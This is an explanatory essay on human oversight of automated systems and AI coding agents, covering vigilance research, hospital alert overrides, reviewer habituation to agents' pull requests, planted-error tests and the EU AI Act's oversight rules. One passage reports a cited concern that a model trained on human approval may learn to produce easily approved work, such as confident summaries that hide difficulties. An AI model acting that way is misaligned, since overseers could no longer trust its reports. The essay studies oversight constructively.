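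People are also bad at keeping watch. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth, who was studying radar operators, had volunteers spend two hours watching a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour. Bainbridge concluded that nobody can effectively watch a display where very little happens for much more than half an hour. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks.

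Mackworth's result applies best to a person who watches an agent work. Someone reviewing a finished program has plenty to read and can set their own pace, but may still show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, some participants in a simulated flight had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, they missed it more often than participants without one. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice when reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

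Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that AI agents make these problems worse. Users have to supervise an agent while trying to get a job done, and the agent produces plans, commands and results faster than anyone can read them. Experienced developers therefore take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also write less code themselves, so their skill at judging it may fade. Mitchell and colleagues sum this up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper takes much of its evidence on fading skills from self-reports and from other kinds of AI tool, so it can't establish how quickly this happens to people who supervise agents.

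### Drug alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have studied a similar problem for years. When a doctor prescribes a drug, software may warn that it interacts badly with another drug the patient takes. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 6,551 of 7,098 such alerts in 2020, or 92%. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review, cites override rates of 49% to 96% across health systems.

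A doctor who overrides an alert may still follow its advice. In Medina, the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27%). If they did what they said, most overrides followed the alert's advice. But a busy doctor can pick whichever reason is quickest to click, so the true share is uncertain.

The number of alerts seems to matter. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites a study in which clinicians' acceptance of alerts fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a patient's visit. At that rate, a doctor would be about a sixth as likely to accept the sixth alert as the first (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). Some of the decline may be because patients who set off many alerts also set off more trivial ones.

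Most alerts can be trivial. At one large hospital in the review, the system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, and staff who looked back at them judged 92% clinically insignificant, leaving about four that mattered. The hospital replaced the system with a more selective one that produced 75% fewer alerts, or about 12 per admission. If the new system kept all the important alerts, about one in three would matter, compared with one in twelve before.

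Other hospitals have tried ranking alerts by severity, requiring a reason for overriding the serious ones, or having software learn which alerts to suppress. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that each approach has looked feasible, but only in single-site studies. Alerts can be worth having even if doctors override most of them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that alert software has been associated with up to 81% fewer medication errors among hospital patients.

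### Reviewers of AI-written code

Programmers usually submit code as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that someone else reviews before it becomes part of the project. AI agents now submit pull requests too. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, examined whether reviewers grow less careful as they see more of this work. They used records from public GitHub projects between January and July 2025, and focused on 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents.

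A reviewer can approve a pull request, request changes, or just leave comments. Yu and colleagues put the reviews in order of the reviewer's experience and divided them into tenths:

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

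Approvals rose by 14.5 percentage points and comments fell by 22%. The approval rate was 42.4%, and most of the remaining reviews were comments without a verdict rather than rejections. Among reviews that gave a verdict, the share approving rose from 71% to 88%.

The 14.5 points may overstate how much individuals changed. The paper does not make clear whether the last tenth covers everyone's latest reviews or mainly those of the busiest reviewers, who may have been more lenient all along. Yu and colleagues also compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, which avoids this problem. Approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, a shift too consistent across 400 people to be chance. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and 20% did not change.

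The researchers then tested several other explanations:

- Easier work: the typical pull request stayed about the same size over the seven months. Size is only a rough guide to difficulty, though.
- The passage of time: the team modelled 343 reviewers separately. For 65% of them, approval became more likely with experience, while only 46% became more likely to approve as the calendar date advanced. This favours experience, but the two are hard to separate because anyone who keeps reviewing gains experience as the months pass.
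- General leniency: the team collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests in the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 37.8% of these and 30.7% of those from agents. By June the figure for human work had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 points below the figure for agents. Reviewers had therefore not become more lenient about everything.
- One improving agent: among people who had reviewed several agents' work, approval rose by similar amounts for Codex (9.4 points), GitHub Copilot (9.8) and Devin (8.7). A fourth agent, Cursor, went the other way, but on very little data.

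The comparison with human-written code uses monthly totals. Only 26 reviewers had enough data for the researchers to follow them individually over time, so some of the divergence may be due to different people doing the reviews.

### Habituation or justified trust

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. Those whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose rate barely changed commented as much as before. If reviewers had only learned that agents write good code, they argue, approvals would have risen but reviewers would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before.

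This argument treats comments as a measure of inspection, but reviewers mostly comment when they find something wrong. If the code improved, a careful reviewer would approve more of it and comment less. An approval also tends to need fewer comments than a request for changes, so comments would fall as approvals rose, whatever the cause.

The comparison with human work also leaves the question open. All four agents received updates during 2025, so their code may have improved while human-written code stayed much the same. Better code would also explain why approval rose for three agents at once. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of that was probably time in a queue, so it doesn't help answer the question. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality and can't rule out that the trust was justified.

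Reviewers therefore clearly became more willing to approve agents' work, but it isn't clear that they became careless. Their greater trust was probably partly justified and partly careless. Even justified trust can be dangerous if it makes people check less. Suppose that 20% of an agent's pull requests have a serious fault and the reviewer catches 80% of those, so 4% of all pull requests are faulty and get through. If the agent improves until only 10% are faulty, but the reviewer relaxes and catches only half of those, 5% get through, which is slightly worse than before.

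### Planted errors

A manager can check whether reviewers are still paying attention by planting errors and seeing if they catch them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, and suggest that a reviewer who misses planted errors should get a break, a different task or retraining. Anthropic's test of dangerous commands worked similarly.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose that banks test human reviewers with planted errors. Software would occasionally show a reviewer a wrong action and intercept it if the reviewer approved it. Their scheme also grades agents by how independently they work. A bank could claim that people approve an agent's actions only if its logs showed that reviewers took time and sometimes edited or rejected what they saw. If the logs showed reflexive approval, the agent would be graded as more autonomous,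 regardless of its settings. Hsu and colleagues have not yet reported any results.

Airports have used planted tests for decades. Software adds pictures of guns, knives and bombs to X-ray images of real passengers' bags, then tells screeners whether they spotted the planted items. Evidence suggests these tests could improve detection as well as measure it. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered images for particular objects. People missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people stay alert for rare ones.

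But planted tests only measure how well people find the kinds of things someone thought to plant. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover US investigators had got mock weapons and explosives past airport security in 67 of 70 attempts, although X-ray screeners had been seeing planted images for years. The investigators tested whole checkpoints, including body scanners and hand searches, so this was not a direct test of the X-ray screeners. It does show that regularly testing one task doesn't guarantee that the whole system works.

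Planted errors would be harder to arrange in code review. A picture of a gun fits in almost any suitcase, but a convincing bug has to suit the program around it, and someone must make sure it never reaches users. A fair measurement also takes many tests. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate from about 56% to 94%, so the method is better for judging a whole team than for ranking its members. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers might use to judge staff. Reviewers who expect to be judged may hunt for planted bugs at the expense of real ones.

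### Rotation, audits and separate reviewers

Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that no one person reviews too much of an agent's work. This would help if attention recovers during a break, but the brain-scan studies of security warnings found only a partial recovery from one day to the next. Moving a reviewer from one agent to another may do little, since approval rose by similar amounts for three of the agents. Rotation also takes people away from code they know well, and a newcomer may miss mistakes that a regular reviewer would spot. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having people alternate between supervising an agent and doing the same work without it. This seems more promising because it keeps up their skills and gives them a rest, though the employer loses some of the time the agent was meant to save.

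Yu and colleagues also propose having a second person check the work whenever a reviewer approves many pull requests in a row. How strongly a long run suggests carelessness depends on the quality of the agent's work. If 97% of that work deserves approval, a perfectly careful reviewer has about a 54% chance of approving any given 20 pull requests in a row (0.97²⁰). Rechecking a random sample of approved work would give a better estimate of what reviewers miss, and would also cover careless reviewers who break up their runs with an occasional trivial objection.

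Mitchell and colleagues would also have the work reviewed by someone who doesn't benefit from approving it. Someone with a deadline has a reason to accept whatever the agent produces. But the person who gave the agent its task knows best what they wanted, so an outside reviewer is more useful for finding security holes than for judging whether the program does the right job. With two reviewers, each can also assume that the other has checked the work properly.

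There is little direct evidence yet that any of these remedies works for AI agents, and users may not like them. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people may prefer systems that let them rely too much on the AI to ones that make them think.

Weak review can also make an agent look safer than it is. Bengio and colleagues describe graduated autonomy, in which people relax approval requirements for an agent as it proves reliable. This is sensible if the proof comes from tests or how the work turned out, but not if it comes from a tired reviewer's approvals. Mitchell and colleagues worry about something similar in training. If developers treat approval as a sign of success, a model may learn to produce work that is easy to approve, such as a confident summary that leaves out the difficulties. They present this as a risk and have not shown it happening.

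### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, which include tools for screening job applicants, scoring credit and assessing claims for public benefits. Most coding agents are not in this category. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the main provision, which requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers must build in safeguards, specify measures for the organisation that uses the system, or do both.

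The people assigned to oversee the system must be able, as far as is appropriate, to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- "remain aware" of automation bias, which the law mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or to override or reverse what it produces; and
- stop it safely.

The organisations that use these systems, known as deployers, have their own duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

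A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people from a distance, for example by matching faces in camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, though these are some of the areas where a false match could do the most harm.

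None of this applies yet. Most high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them six days beforehand. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The regulation cites delays in writing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the standards will set out how providers can comply.

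Many systems will have even more time. A system already on the market before its starting date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

Article 14's clause on automation bias is weak. Providers must enable overseers to stay aware of the bias, but people who know about a bias can still have it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that more accurate systems are harder to supervise because people trust them more and notice fewer of their failures. It also says that Article 14 does not acknowledge such problems. That is too harsh, since the current text names automation bias, but Article 14 offers no remedy beyond awareness. "Effectively overseen" could reasonably mean that overseers catch most of a system's errors,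 but Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure it.

### Green's criticism and the replies

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 41 policies that called for human oversight and identified two flaws. First, people mostly can't do the oversight that the policies require. Second, because the policies are written as if people can, governments can adopt faulty or controversial algorithms by promising that a person will check the results. The public gets a false sense of security, and the agency and its supplier can avoid responsibility for any harm the algorithms cause.

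Working conditions add to the problem. Green said in 2025 that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Hindi, 2025, *Green*). Article 26 requires deployers to give overseers the necessary support, which should include enough time, but it doesn't specify how much.

People do sometimes correct algorithms, and Green himself discusses a case from child welfare. A technical fault caused a risk-scoring tool to show wrong scores to staff who were deciding which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that the staff were more likely to override a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They could do so because they had other information about each family, including what the caller had said.

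A 2025 experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre was less encouraging. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. This is partly because discrimination is hard to see in a single case, even for an attentive overseer. A rejected woman may look like any other rejected applicant, and the pattern appears only when somebody compares hundreds of decisions.

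Defenders of the AI Act can also point out that oversight is only one of its requirements. High-risk systems must meet separate standards, such as those for accuracy and data quality, and Article 14 particularly targets risks that remain despite those standards. Green's criticism therefore applies less to the Act as a whole than to a policy that relies on a human reviewer alone. It still applies to an organisation that uses the reviewer as an excuse for a bad system, which the law's general wording makes easier to do.

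Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the decision. This is a heavy burden for a minor tool, but reasonable for a system used to decide whether someone gets a benefit or keeps their child. Planted errors could provide some of the evidence on whether reviewers catch individual mistakes, and statistical checks could be used to look for discrimination. The people writing the AI Act's technical standards could ask for both before the rules take effect in December 2027.
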